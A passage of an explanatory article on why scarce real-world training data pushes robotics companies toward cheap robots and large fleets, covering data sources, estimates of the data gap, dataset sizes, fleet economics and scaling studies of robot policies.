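# Why scarce real-world data pushes robotics companies toward cheap hardware and large deployments

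## What a robot learns from, and how little of it exists

In robot learning, a machine learns its behaviour from examples or trial and error instead of following a program that an engineer writes motion by motion. Factories have used such programs for decades, and they work for a welding arm because nothing around it changes. Homes, shops and parcel depots change constantly, so companies now train neural networks for these places on recordings of robots doing things. Very few such recordings exist, and many robotics companies conclude that they should deploy large numbers of cheap robots to make more. Whether they are right depends partly on what a recording is and how many there are.

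### One recorded attempt

The network that drives such a robot, called its policy, learns to turn camera images and sensor readings into movements. In the 2024 talk *Data Pyramid and Data Flywheel for Robotic Foundation Models*, Yuke Zhu sketched a design for humanoid robots in which the policy runs roughly 20 to 50 times a second. Each time, it takes in the latest images, the joint positions and usually an instruction in words, and outputs the next movement.

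Most policies for handling objects learn by imitation. A person does the task, often by teleoperation, which means controlling the robot through a matching pair of arms or a headset. The recording, called a demonstration, includes images of the task and the movements that accomplished it. Training then adjusts the policy's neural network until the images from any moment of the recording produce roughly the movement the person chose at that moment. This requires a recorded movement for every image, which is one reason suitable data is scarce.

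The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026), a book-length survey of the field, writes one recorded attempt, or trajectory, as

$$\tau = \left(c,\ g,\ \{(o_t,\ \zeta_t,\ a_t^{\text{cmd}},\ a_t^{\text{exec}},\ e_t,\ \Delta t_t)\}_{t=0}^{T},\ y\right)$$

When a robot opens a drawer, the term *c* holds the conditions, above all the embodiment, meaning the particular robot body, including its arms, hands, joints and sensors. The goal *g* is "open the drawer". Each instant *t* has entries for the observation *o* (camera images, joint positions), an optional estimate *ζ* of things like how far out the drawer is, the command sent to the motors, the motors' measured movement, any event *e*, and the time elapsed. An event might be the fingers touching the handle, or an intervention, in which a person takes over from a robot that is failing or about to fail. The last term, *y*, is the outcome.

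Keeping the command separate from the response is useful when the gripper touches something. If the command was to close completely and the fingers stopped two centimetres apart, there is something between them, such as a handle.

Written text cannot fill most of these fields. Ordinary video supplies the images. A clip of somebody cracking an egg shows the fingers from one side, in two dimensions, with no joint angles, grip force or command that a robot could repeat. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video. Plenty of it shows people cooking and folding laundry, but he regards recovering precise finger motion from it as a grand challenge with no solution in sight. Software can estimate where a wrist went, but *Physical AI* classifies such estimates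 as "action proxies" because somebody still has to convert them into movements that a different body can make.

Commands recorded on one real robot don't always transfer to another, either. Open X-Embodiment, a large dataset pooled from many robots, converts their actions into one format of seven numbers. But the robots use different coordinate frames and control modes, so the same seven numbers can move two arms differently.

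### The data pyramid

Roboticists often arrange their data sources as a pyramid, with cheap, plentiful data at the bottom and scarce, directly usable data at the top. Zhu drew three layers: web data, synthetic data and real-world data. *Physical AI* divides the real-world layer further.

Text and images from the web form the base layer of a robot's training data. They show what a drawer is and what people do with one, but they contain no physical interaction. Developers usually add this layer by building a robot policy from a vision-language model, a network already trained on web text and images.

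Next comes human video, and the useful kind is egocentric video, recorded by a camera worn by the person doing the task. It captures real hands and physics in real kitchens, but none of the measurements a robot would record about its own body. One layer up is data from handheld grippers, which resemble a robot's gripper and have a camera attached. A person carries one around and works with it while it records the path of the tool and the opening of the fingers, which transfer well to a robot with the same fingers. Because no robot arm is involved, the recording has no arm joint data, and it includes forces only if the device has touch sensors. A robot also might not be able to reach where the person reached.

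Teleoperation records every field of the formula on the robot body that will later do the work. But the volume of data is limited because it grows only in line with time, money and human effort, according to Zhu's slides. Goldberg says in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that eight hours of work yield eight more hours of data. The recordings also reflect the operator's habits and the equipment's delays.

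At the very top is the robot's own experience, recorded while the policy acts by itself. These recordings include the situations a policy gets into by making mistakes, which good demonstrations mostly leave out. A small error puts the arm somewhere no demonstrator put it, which makes the next movement worse, and the errors compound. *Physical AI* restates a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell that if a policy errs with probability *ε* at each step in the situations the demonstrator encountered, its extra error over a task of *T* steps can grow as *T²ε*, so doubling the length of a task can quadruple the extra error. For this reason, researchers trust a policy's closed-loop success rate, the share of attempts it completes while acting on its own, more than its prediction error on recordings. However, a robot that repeats what it can already do records many hours of data with little new information.

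Simulation doesn't fit neatly into this picture, and *Physical AI* draws it off to one side. A simulator supplies exact commands at almost no cost per attempt, but it has to calculate their effects, and it often gets contact and friction wrong. Goldberg gives the example of a glass of water, where an error of less than a millimetre makes the difference between carrying the glass and dropping it.

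Developers use the layers together. Pretraining is broad training on a large mixed dataset, and post-training is further training on a particular task or robot. A robot foundation model is pretrained on many tasks so that others can adapt it to particular robots and jobs. Zhu's last diagram turns the pyramid upside down because he expects widespread deployment to make real-world robot data the largest layer. This would happen through a data flywheel, a loop in which deployed robots produce data that improve the model, and the better model leads to more deployment.

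### Where the 100,000 years come from

The best-known figure for the shortage is Goldberg's "100,000-year data gap". The idea behind it came from Kevin Black, a researcher at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, who proposed measuring both language data and robot data in hours of a person's or a robot's time.

The language side takes some conversion. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Goldberg and his students turned the tokens into words and the words into reading time, at an average speed of 238 words per minute, as he explained on The Investor's Podcast's *The Real Robotics Timeline w/ Ken Goldberg* (2025). That is 14,280 words an hour. For Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, he gives a total of 1.2 billion hours in A3's *Solving Robotics’ Hardest Problems* (2025), which works out at some 17 trillion words. He counts a year as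 about 10,000 hours and gets 120,000 years. (A year of reading day and night has 8,760 hours, which would make it 137,000, but nothing hangs on that.)

Robot data needs no conversion because teleoperation is already measured in hours. Goldberg puts the joint effort by Google and a group of universities at about 3,000 hours. Physical Intelligence then announced 10,000 hours, collected by many people working in shifts. That is about one year, the widely cited figure for robot data, compared with the 100,000 years a person would need to read the text used to train a large language model. The one-year figure leaves out robots doing paid work, such as the parcel sorters of Goldberg's own company, Ambi Robotics, which had logged 22 years by then.

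Goldberg calls the comparison "somewhat naive" and admits to exaggerating to make a point. His editorial still suggests that, at current collection rates, a general-purpose robot is 100,000 years off. This estimate is the weakest step in his argument because it assumes a constant collection rate, and the rate changed before the end of 2025.

The 100,000 years also measure only the text that one language model was trained on. Nobody has shown that a robot needs that much data, or that this amount would be enough. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion words, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, and reading them at Goldberg's speed would take around four million years, so his occasional description of the figure as all the text on the internet can't be right.

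A robot might need much less data than a language model, since a policy built on a vision-language model inherits much of what that model has learned. *Physical AI* cites Physical Intelligence's model π0.5. Only 2.4 percent of the examples in its first training phase came from mobile robots working in homes, yet it could control such robots in homes that were not in its training data. Goldberg thinks robots need more data than language models do. He told 80,000 Hours that language is a string drawn from perhaps 20,000 common words, whereas an object in space has six degrees of freedom and a hand with fingers has about twenty, and the possibilities multiply with each one. Both arguments are reasonable, and no scaling law, a fitted formula that relates error or success to the amount of data, yet settles the question for robots.

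Much of each hour a robot records is repetitive. Successive camera frames look nearly alike, and so do the first and the fiftieth folding of one towel on one table. In *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, published on It Can Think, the roboticist Chris Paxton accounts for this in a rival estimate by counting only one useful token per camera frame, at ten frames a second. At that rate, a single robot would need to record nonstop for some 6,300 years to collect two trillion tokens, about as many as went into the language model Llama 2. He multiplies by ten for idle and useless time and rounds up to 70,000 years.

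This agrees with Goldberg's estimate, but only because it counts each frame as one token. Paxton notes that an image amounts to hundreds of tokens, which he discounts as repetitive. Counting even one hundred per frame would reduce the 6,300 years to 63. He also divides the 70,000 years by 1,000 for a fleet of robots, by ten for simulation and by ten again for human video, which gives 0.7 years and a cost of perhaps a billion dollars. Because reasonable assumptions can change the estimate by a factor of a hundred, it is good evidence that robot data are scarce but poor evidence about how long the scarcity will last.

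### The datasets at the end of 2026

Karl Pertsch, an organiser of Open X-Embodiment, recalled in IBM Think's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* that the largest datasets in robot research around 2023 held a few tens of hours of data. Open X-Embodiment pooled 60 datasets from 34 laboratories and reached about 2,000 hours. Collecting the data is slow. In the DROID project, 50 people at 13 institutions spent a year recording one type of arm in as many real places as possible, and they collected 350 hours, an average of seven hours each.

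Understanding AI reported in September 2026 that ABC-130K is now the largest openly available set of robot recordings. Its dataset card describes teleoperated stations with two six-jointed arms. Model developers add their own recordings, as in *ZERITH V2.5* (2026), or pool what others have released, as in *RoboAtom* (2026). Much larger totals come from human video, including the collection NVIDIA used to pretrain its EgoScale policy and one listed in Labellerr's *10 Egocentric Datasets Reshaping Robotics and AI in 2026*. The table converts hours into years of continuous recording, for comparison with Goldberg's figure.

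| Dataset | Recorded with | Attempts | Hours | Years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | 22 kinds of robot | over 1,000,000 | about 2,000 | 0.2 | *Physical AI*, IBM Think |
| DROID | Franka arms, teleoperated | 76,000 | 350 | 0.04 | *Physical AI* |
| AgiBot World | 100 two-armed robots | 1,003,672 | – | – | *Physical AI* |
| ABC-130K | pairs of YAM arms, teleoperated | 130,703 | 3,591 | 0.4 | *ZERITH V2.5* |
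| ZERITH's own recordings | ZERITH H1 robots | – | 6,000 | 0.7 | *ZERITH V2.5* |
| Physical Intelligence (2024) | teleoperated robots | – | 10,000 | 1.1 | A3 |
| RoboAtom-Data | 16 pooled sources, real and simulated | 1,446,974 | 16,882 (9,375 on real robots) | 1.9 (1.1) | *RoboAtom* |
| EgoScale | egocentric video | – | 20,854 | 2.4 | NVIDIA |
| Generalist AI (2025) | real-world manipulation, in one total | – | over 270,000 | 31 | *Physical AI* |
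| Egocentric-1M | egocentric video | – | about 1,000,000 | 114 | Labellerr |

The number of attempts is nearly useless for comparing these collections. An average attempt lasts about 7 seconds in Open X-Embodiment, 17 in DROID and 99 in ABC-130K, so ABC-130K has nearly twice as many hours as Open X-Embodiment with an eighth of the attempts.

Since August 2025, the gap has hardly narrowed in open data from real robots, but companies have collected much more in private. *RoboAtom* pools 16 sources and gets 9,375 real-robot hours, about the one year that Goldberg started from. Generalist AI has 270,000 hours, or 31 years, which cuts the ratio from 100,000 to 1 down to about 3,200 to 1 if Goldberg's figure for language data still holds. That total covers manipulation data generally, and some of it may not be robot-hours, meaning hours of recorded operation by one robot. In CnTechPost's *Agibot's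 new dataset aims to push robots out of lab* (2026), an executive put the humanoid industry's data at the 100,000-hour level, or about 11 years, and called it insufficient.

With Egocentric-1M, the ratio drops below 900 to 1. The figure comes from the blog of Labellerr, a data vendor, and the recordings contain no robot commands. Still, the blog reports that a company called Build AI expanded the collection from 10,000 hours in November 2025 to a million in April 2026, using people and cameras but no robots.

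## The argument from scarce data to cheap robots

Build AI collected a million hours of data by recording people. Many robotics companies expect to collect theirs by deploying large numbers of robots. They can only afford this if each robot is cheap, so the shortage of data gives them a reason to cut prices. This argument has six steps, and someone could accept five of them and still reject the conclusion.

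### Six premises and how to test them

1. Too little real-world data is what holds robots back. The idea comes from language models, whose recent progress Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, puts down largely to vast amounts of training data. The test for robots is to add real recordings, change nothing else, and see whether the closed-loop success rate keeps rising. If it levels off early, or if a better hand would raise it more, something other than data is the limit.
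2. More robots at work produce more data. Usage logs would settle this. Shipment figures can't, since a robot in a storeroom records nothing.
3. Price keeps the number of working robots down. In that case a price cut should attract buyers who use the robot every day. If customers hold back because the robot can't do the job, a cheaper one won't change much.
4. The recordings reach the maker. The evidence here is in contracts and upload records. A buyer may not want film of a production line or a bedroom to leave the building.
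5. The recordings improve the model. Developers could train the same policy with and without the fleet's data and compare the two on new tasks. Many companies can't run that test yet. In Gasgoo's *Embodied AI Faces More Than Just a Data Shortage* (2026), Wu Wei, chief executive of Manifold AI, says that robotics firms concentrate on collecting data and lack the later stages of cleaning, labelling and quality control.
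6. A better model sells more robots. Orders should rise after a software update even if the price stays put. They may not if every rival's robot improves at the same pace.

### What a fleet yields

Steps two, four and five involve quantities, and a simple formula connects them:

$$D = N \times H \times r \times i$$

Here *D* is the hours of useful data a company gains in a year, *N* is the number of robots, and *H* is the hours each one works. The share of those hours that is recorded and returned to the maker is *r*, and *i* is the share of returned hours that are informative, meaning they contain something the model hasn't already learned.

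One hypothetical company sells 10,000 cheap robots to buyers who use them occasionally and mostly keep the recordings to themselves. Another keeps ownership of 1,000 robots, runs them for two shifts a day and changes their tasks often.

| | 10,000 robots, sold | 1,000 robots, kept |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per robot per year | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Total hours | 10 million | 4 million |
| Recorded and returned | 10% (1 million) | 90% (3.6 million) |
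| Informative | 5% (50,000) | 10% (360,000) |

The company with a tenth of the robots gets seven times as much useful data. The other company would need 72,000 robots to catch up through sales alone. It could also catch up by persuading its existing buyers to return 72 percent of their recordings, which might cost less.

Usually only *N* is public. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites Counterpoint Research's count of more than 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first three quarters of 2026. Theme parks, shops and public venues were behind most of the latest growth. If each of those robots worked 2,000 hours a year, together they would log 76 million hours annually. Yao Maoqing, a senior vice president at the Chinese humanoid maker AgiBot, told Gasgoo that robots need about 100 million hours to reach a 70 to 80 percent success rate on common tasks. If makers got back only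 a tenth of the hours, as in the example, collecting 100 million would take about 13 years. Yao runs an AgiBot subsidiary that sells data services, so he has a commercial interest in a high estimate.

### Selling, renting and keeping the robots

AgiBot makes the most direct case for selling robots. "The more robots are deployed, the faster the flywheel spins," its president, Peng Zhihui, said in April 2026, according to Cheng, in *After mass production, Agibot shifts focus to architecture and ecosystem*. He expected the flywheel to begin accelerating that year. AgiBot had built its 10,000th robot in March, and in July it forecast shipments of 40,000 to 50,000 for the year, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). Counterpoint's market shares imply about 14,000 AgiBot humanoids by the end of September, so the forecast was far too high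 unless it includes other kinds of robot. Peng said AgiBot also sells data-collection products and builds open datasets because data is scarce.

1X, which makes a household humanoid called NEO, emphasizes variety more than numbers. Its founder, Bernt Børnich, wants NEO in many different homes, sometimes with a person controlling it. "Intelligence comes from diversity of thought," he says in Freethink's *Humanoid helpers are now entering our homes*, and he told NVIDIA's podcast that robots "have to live and learn among us". In the formula, he wants a high *i*. According to Humanoid Future's *The Neo Home Robot*, customers can buy NEO for $20,000 or rent it for $500 a month, which adds up to the purchase price after 40 months.

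A company that rents out robots, or charges for the work they do, can require customers to return data as part of the service contract. It also sees every breakdown because it does the repairs, but it has to pay for all the hardware up front. Foundation, an American humanoid company, works this way. It starts with repetitive factory jobs that workers tend to quit, and a remote operator takes over when the robot gets stuck. Sacra's *Humanoids win through data* describes how each rescue becomes a labelled example of failure for retraining. Foundation's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, calls building a real-world data flywheel the "primary battleground" in Sacra's *Deployments Create Training Flywheel*.

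Tesla's plan for its humanoid robot, Optimus, needs no customers at first. Elon Musk told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that Tesla would "build a lot of robots" and have at least 10,000 of them, perhaps 20,000 to 30,000, practise in an "Optimus Academy". Millions of simulated robots would do most of the practising, and the real ones would show where the simulation is wrong. By October his figure was 10,000 to 20,000 robots (Stanciuc, 2026, *Musk says training Tesla’s Optimus robots is like raising a toddler*). Tesla was then building several hundred a week (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*). At 300 a week, it would take about eight months to build enough robots for the smallest academy. Lambert also reports that the robots' hands break.

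Low cost matters to Tesla too, but for Tesla that means what it costs to make the robot, since nobody is buying it. An in-house fleet doesn't yet create a feedback loop, because better models don't lead to more robots until customers pay for the robots. Until then, Tesla is paying to collect the data with its own money.

Figure, a Californian humanoid maker, divides the robots it builds between research, data collection, housework trials and commercial projects. When it had delivered more than 350 of its third-generation robots, it described each one as "a data-collection engine" and wrote that its capabilities were growing with fleet size. Its example was a robot that uses its cameras to climb stairs. But Figure trained that skill entirely in simulation and moved it to the robot without real-world fine-tuning, so it is no evidence that a larger fleet makes a better model. The fleet did expose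 faults too rare to show up in a few machines, which engineers could then diagnose and fix. This benefit of scale improves the machine more than the policy.

### When it pays to sell at a loss

A robot maker may sell below cost if the robots it sells bring in data. Economists have long explained low prices in a similar way, through learning by doing. A firm's production costs fall as it makes more units, so it gives up profit early to lower its later costs. *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) studies firms that learn from their customers' data instead. This learning raises what buyers will pay without changing production costs, so the winning firm can charge more over time.

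Either motive could produce a cheap robot, and so could ordinary progress. The founder of the Chinese company EngineAI puts the cost of a humanoid that can run at about 100,000 yuan ($14,000), down from several million a few years ago. He credits better technology and a maturing supply chain (Yicai Global, *Falling Costs, Converging Hardware Push Humanoid Robot Race Toward AI*, 2026). A low price alone is therefore weak evidence that a company is paying for data.

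In Hagiu and Wright's basic model, an incumbent *I* and an entrant *E* compete for the same customers in every period. A buyer values firm *I*'s product at $s_I + f_I(n_I)$. The first term is the product's worth without any learning, and the second is what learning has added after $n_I$ periods of sales. The added value rises with sales until there is nothing left to learn, then stays flat. To win this period's customers, a firm will offer a discount up to the difference between its future profits if it wins and if it loses, with later profits counting for less. The entrant wins from now on if its advantage in basic quality, $s_E - s_I$, is at least

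$$\Delta = (1-\delta)\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\delta^{j}\left[f_I(n_I+j)-f_E(n_E+j)\right]$$

where *δ*, between 0 and 1, is the value today of a dollar earned next period. The sum compares what each firm would learn if it won every customer from now on. What each has already learned is only the starting point.

Suppose two robots differ only in their software. The incumbent has learned all it can, which adds $10,000 to what a customer will pay each year. The entrant has no data yet, but each year of sales will add $5,000 until the total reaches $20,000. With *δ* at 0.9, Δ is about −$5,500, so the entrant wins, and would win even with a slightly worse machine. It has to charge $10,000 below cost in the first year and $5,000 below in the second, but these losses are worth taking because it breaks even in the third year, then makes $5,000 per robot in the fourth and $10,000 a year after that.

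In the model, the eventual loser also prices below cost in some cases, because it would profit if it won. Selling a robot at a loss therefore shows only that its maker hopes to win. Investors are funding these hopes heavily, having put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots in 2026 by late November, according to *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

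A lead in data lasts longer when firms share the same learning curve and still have a lot to learn. It disappears when a rival learns faster from each hour of data or keeps learning after the leader has stopped. Hagiu and Wright also look at S-shaped learning, where data adds nothing until a firm has a minimum amount, then adds value steadily, then stops adding any. Robots plausibly follow this pattern, since customers have little use for one that fails every fifth attempt. Before any firm reaches the minimum, its position depends on how much more data it needs, so a firm with more data can be further from the minimum if its method needs more. Anything that brings the leader and a follower equally closer to the minimum, such as a new source of data, helps the leader. Once both are improving steadily, a shortcut to the point where more data stops helping benefits the follower.

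In the model, an entrant also offers smaller discounts now if it expects to receive the incumbent's data later. By the same logic, robot makers have less reason to sell at a loss if they can download a rival's dataset or buy video of people doing chores.

Peng predicted that AgiBot's flywheel would create "exponential network effects". A network effect means that a product becomes more valuable to each user as others join, so buyers want to choose what everyone else will choose. Hagiu and Wright find that learning from customers creates one only under certain conditions, such as when people buy a product once and it keeps improving afterwards. A robot with software updates fits that description well. Its buyer has to guess which maker will still be collecting data in five years, and if most people expect that to be the incumbent, an entrant has a harder time even with a better robot. Renting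 a robot commits the customer much less. Hagiu and Wright write in *Data-enabled learning* that in most industries, network effects from learning are weaker than ordinary ones and less likely to lock customers in. In Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge*, Hagiu calls the belief that a cycle of data and customers eventually pushes competitors aside "usually wrong".

### Robots have to be useful first

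Deepak Pathak, chief executive of Skild, a startup that builds robot foundation models, told Understanding AI that the flywheel has a "chicken-and-egg problem". A robot has to do some useful work before it can produce good data on the job, and teaching it to do that work probably takes a lot of data. Companies therefore need a way to collect data at scale before they deploy anything commercially, and the first to find one could gain a large advantage. Skild is betting on training in widely varied simulations.

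The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel pointed out the same difficulty to Musk: Tesla can't send out robots that don't work to gather data. Musk agreed and proposed the academy as a solution. Tesla's cars never had this problem, because people buy a car to drive it, whether or not its software can. Optimus has shown how hard the problem is. In January 2025 Musk was confident that several thousand of the robots would be doing useful things by the end of the year. A year later he admitted that none was doing useful work in Tesla's factories, as Electrek (2026) reported. Tesla now aims to deliver to customers in late 2027. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) lists the hands, durability and AI as the obstacles, none of which a lower price would fix.

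One way out is to start with a task so narrow that a robot can already do it. AgiBot has robots sorting good products from faulty ones in a factory, and it reports a 100 percent success rate. AgiBot's Yao told the Shanghai government that the first workstation took about four months to set up and later copies took one to two weeks. This is a sound way to sell robots but a much weaker way to gather data. Each copy does nearly the same thing as the first, so it is quick to set up but adds little new information.

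Chris Paxton makes this objection in It Can Think's *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?*. Most useful jobs, he writes, require a success rate of 97 to 99.9 percent or higher. The easiest way to reach that rate is to fix where the parts arrive and what they look like, but data from such a restricted job doesn't help with the next one. Even with these restrictions, progress can be slow. Xiaomi needed about four months to raise a robot's success rate at inserting self-tapping nuts from 90.2 to 98 percent. Paxton thinks developers can collect all the data such a task requires beforehand, without a flywheel. His objection is strongest for assembly lines. It is weaker for Foundation's factory jobs, where operators step in when something unusual happens, but only if unusual events are frequent enough.

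The other solution is to have a person supply the skill the robot lacks. According to Sacra's *1X Teleoperated Home Robot Service*, NEO's early work in homes depends largely on vetted operators in virtual-reality headsets, whom owners book through an app. The robot is useful from the first day, and every session records a demonstration in a real home. Paxton accepts that homes are an exception to his argument because new situations keep arising there. However, he calls this kind of on-demand help an "excruciating" way to collect data.

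Help from remote operators is also expensive. Assuming an operator costs $20 an hour, the $500 monthly fee covers 25 hours of help and leaves nothing for the robot. While people do most of the work, the amount of data grows with the number of operators, and a cheaper robot reduces only the smaller part of the cost. That changes if NEO needs less help each month. If it doesn't, 1X will pay about as much for an hour of data as any company that hires people to teleoperate robots, though customers will cover part of the wages.

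## What more data does for a robot's performance

Robot data is worth buying only if more of it makes robots better, whatever an hour of it costs 1X. The first of the six premises rests on the assumption that it does. Researchers test this assumption with scaling studies, and since 2024 a few of these have used enough data and enough real robots to produce usable results.

### How a scaling study works

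Researchers train the same model several times on different amounts of data, then test each version on tasks or in places it hasn't encountered. The larger datasets normally contain the smaller ones, so the comparison isn't between unrelated collections. The sizes rise by multiples (100, 200, 400 hours), and the researchers fit a scaling law to the results to estimate how the model would perform with a larger dataset before anyone pays for it.

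In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 real-world robot attempts. In one task, an arm picks up a capped drinks bottle, tips it over a mug and sets it down on a coaster. People recorded this with handheld grippers in 32 places, with a different bottle and mug in each, and ended up with about 114 usable demonstrations per place. The researchers trained 21 policies on different numbers of places and demonstrations, then tested them all in eight new places. In each new place, they ran the policies in shuffled order from the same starting position and scored each step of the task from 0 to 3. They did this five times per place, moving the objects between rounds.

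Each policy still gets only 40 attempts. If a policy succeeds in 20 of them, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 65 percent, so a single comparison between two policies is weak evidence. The pattern across all 21 policies is much more reliable.

Most researchers don't have the resources to run thousands of robot attempts, so they measure prediction error instead. They show the policy recordings it wasn't trained on, compare the movement it predicts with the movement the person made, and average the squared differences. This doesn't require a robot. Most scaling curves in robotics therefore plot prediction error, and readers need to know how far to trust it.

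### Why prediction error misleads

Lin and colleagues compared prediction error with their robot scores. They had adapted the policy's image network to the bottle task in two ways, by adjusting all of its weights and by LoRA, a technique that trains only a small set of added weights. LoRA had the lower prediction error, 0.0049 against 0.0060, but scored 0.72 out of 1 on the real robot, while full adjustment scored 0.90. In another of their experiments, which varied places and objects together, prediction error tracked the robot score almost perfectly. Nobody could have told beforehand when the two would agree, and the team ended up using prediction error mainly to spot policies with obvious faults.

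*Physical AI* cites the same problem in the robomimic study, where the version of a policy with the lowest error on held-out recordings did significantly worse than the version that succeeded most often.

Prediction error may not match a robot's real performance because it counts every moment equally, while a task often depends on a few, such as the half second in which the fingers close on a handle. The error can also be large for a movement that would have worked, as when a person in the recording reached around a cup from the left and the policy reaches from the right. And because a recording doesn't change in response to the policy's actions, prediction error misses the way small mistakes compound on a real robot.

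Prediction error usually falls as data is added, and in a driving study that *Physical AI* describes, driving performance improved as the error fell. But falling error is only indirect evidence that a robot will succeed at its task more often.

### Variety against repetition

Lin and colleagues' main result is easy to see in the robot's scores on the bottle task. The left half of the table shows scores as places are added, each with its own bottle and mug, while the right half shows scores as demonstrations are added and the number of places stays at 16. The two halves come from separate test sessions, so scores are comparable only within a column.

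| Places | Score | Demonstrations, 16 places | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 200 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 400 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 800 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 1,600 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 0.76 | 3,200 | 0.79 |
| 32 | 0.88 | 6,400 | 0.73 |

Thirty-two times as many demonstrations from the same 16 places did nothing for the score. Adding places kept raising it.

In the left half, more places also meant more demonstrations, so a fairer comparison uses the raw scores of policies trained on the same amount of data. Policies trained on about 456 demonstrations scored 0.59 when the demonstrations came from four places and 0.77 when they came from 32. Spreading the same amount of data across more places closed more than 40 percent of the gap to a perfect score.

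That gap shrank by a similar fraction each time the number of places doubled, roughly following a power law. The policy trained in 32 places scored 0.92 on the second main task, putting a computer mouse on its pad. On the fitted curve, a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 places, though nobody has tested that prediction.

The researchers advise collecting data in as many places as possible, with one new object and about 50 demonstrations in each. They tested this on two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data for both tasks in one afternoon. In places that were not in the training data, the policies succeeded in 87.5 percent of attempts at folding the towel and 90 percent at unplugging the charger.

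An afternoon was enough partly because the policy's image network had already been trained on a very large set of ordinary images. When the researchers started the same network from random weights, the score on the bottle task fell to 0.03. Each policy also learned only one fairly easy task, and harder tasks may need more than 50 demonstrations per place.

Training on a wider variety of robot bodies also seems to help. *Physical AI* describes a study of walking robots with about 1,000 computer-generated bodies, in which adding new bodies improved performance on unfamiliar bodies far more than adding data from the same ones.

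### Diminishing returns

The largest manipulation dataset in any of these studies is Generalist AI's 270,000 hours, on which the company trained a family of models called GEN-0. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) gives the law that fits its results:

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

*L* is the prediction error on a task after post-training, and *D* is the amount of pretraining data. The constant *D_c* is the amount of data at which the error would equal 1. The exponent *α* determines how fast the error falls as data increases. Doubling the data multiplies the error by $2^{-\alpha}$, whether the data grows from one hour to two or from one million hours to two million.

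Suppose *α* is 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration. Each doubling then cuts the error by 13 percent, and halving it takes $2^{1/0.2}$, or 32, times as much data. Generalist said in November 2025 that it was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. Starting from 270,000 hours and staying at that rate, it would progress like this:

| Total data (hours) | Error, relative to the start | Time needed |
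|---|---|---|
| 270,000 | 1.00 | – |
| 540,000 | 0.87 | 27 weeks |
| 1.08 million | 0.76 | 1.6 years |
| 2.16 million | 0.66 | 3.6 years |
| 8.64 million | 0.50 | 16 years |

A company that collects data at a constant rate improves more and more slowly. To keep the error falling by 13 percent a year, it has to double its total data every year. This is the best argument for a data flywheel, since a fleet that grows in proportion to its size is one of the few things that could keep doubling the total. Generalist, which collects data with thousands of devices and robots around the world, says its collection rate is accelerating.

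The formula is also optimistic, because it lets the error fall towards zero. Many scaling laws add a floor, an error that no amount of data removes. *RoboJEPA* (2026) fits such laws to a world model, a network that predicts what will happen when a robot moves. The two curves that fit best both give a floor of about 0.2 for recordings from real DROID robots, and the model's error is already close to that with its current training and data. Floors are hard to measure, though, and Lin and colleagues left one out of their law because they had only six data points to fit.

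A model can also be too small to keep improving. At Generalist, models with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) soon stopped improving during training, while those with six and seven billion continued. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) found that adding data mattered more than changing the model's size from 2.6 to 10.5 billion parameters. It trained a model of about five billion parameters on 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of data from handheld grippers, and every increase lowered the error. The two smallest datasets led to overfitting, in which a model memorises its recordings and gets worse on new ones. The Generalist and Xiaomi results are consistent if performance is limited by whichever is scarcer, data or parameters. A model of 2.6 billion parameters was probably already big enough for Xiaomi's 20,000 hours, and a model of one billion wasn't big enough for Generalist's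 270,000.

Both companies then tested their models on real robots. Generalist post-trained its models on only 5.6 hours of recordings per set of tasks, and in blind tests the models with more pretraining data succeeded more often. With all of the 550-plus hours of task recordings, success rates on some tasks peaked at 99 percent. Generalist released a successor to these models, GEN-1, in April 2026. Xiaomi's better-pretrained models also did better in unfamiliar places.

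Generalist also reports that the quality and diversity of data matter more than its volume. It compared eight pretraining datasets from three suppliers. On tasks that need dexterity, the model trained on the worst dataset had an error 4.6 percent higher than the model trained on the best. With the illustrative *α* of 0.2, making up that difference would take about 25 percent more data. Generalist doesn't list the size of each dataset, so its comparison is weaker evidence for variety than Lin and colleagues' experiment.

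The curves in the GEN-0 announcement show errors still falling as data grew, so the models could have benefited from more. They don't support the announcement's heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data", but a company with enough money can now get more data.

### What the next thousand hours buys

Success rates are more useful to a customer than errors, and AgiBot published them in *GE-Act 2.0* (2026). Its researchers trained four versions of a model on 300, 1,200, 5,000 and 30,000 hours of recordings. They tested each version on 100 short tasks, such as picking, stacking, wiping and pouring, with ten attempts per task. The rooms, lighting and objects were new, and the model got no practice on the tasks beforehand.

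Of the two robots used, G1-OP supplied more than half of the training hours and G2-90D supplied less than 2 percent. The table shows each gain in success divided by the thousands of hours added since the previous version.

| Training hours | G1-OP success | Points per extra 1,000 hours | G2-90D success | Points per extra 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 17.1% | – | 13.4% | – |
| 1,200 | 22.6% | 6.1 | 21.0% | 8.4 |
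| 5,000 | 27.3% | 1.2 | 23.5% | 0.7 |
| 30,000 | 44.1% | 0.7 | 31.1% | 0.3 |

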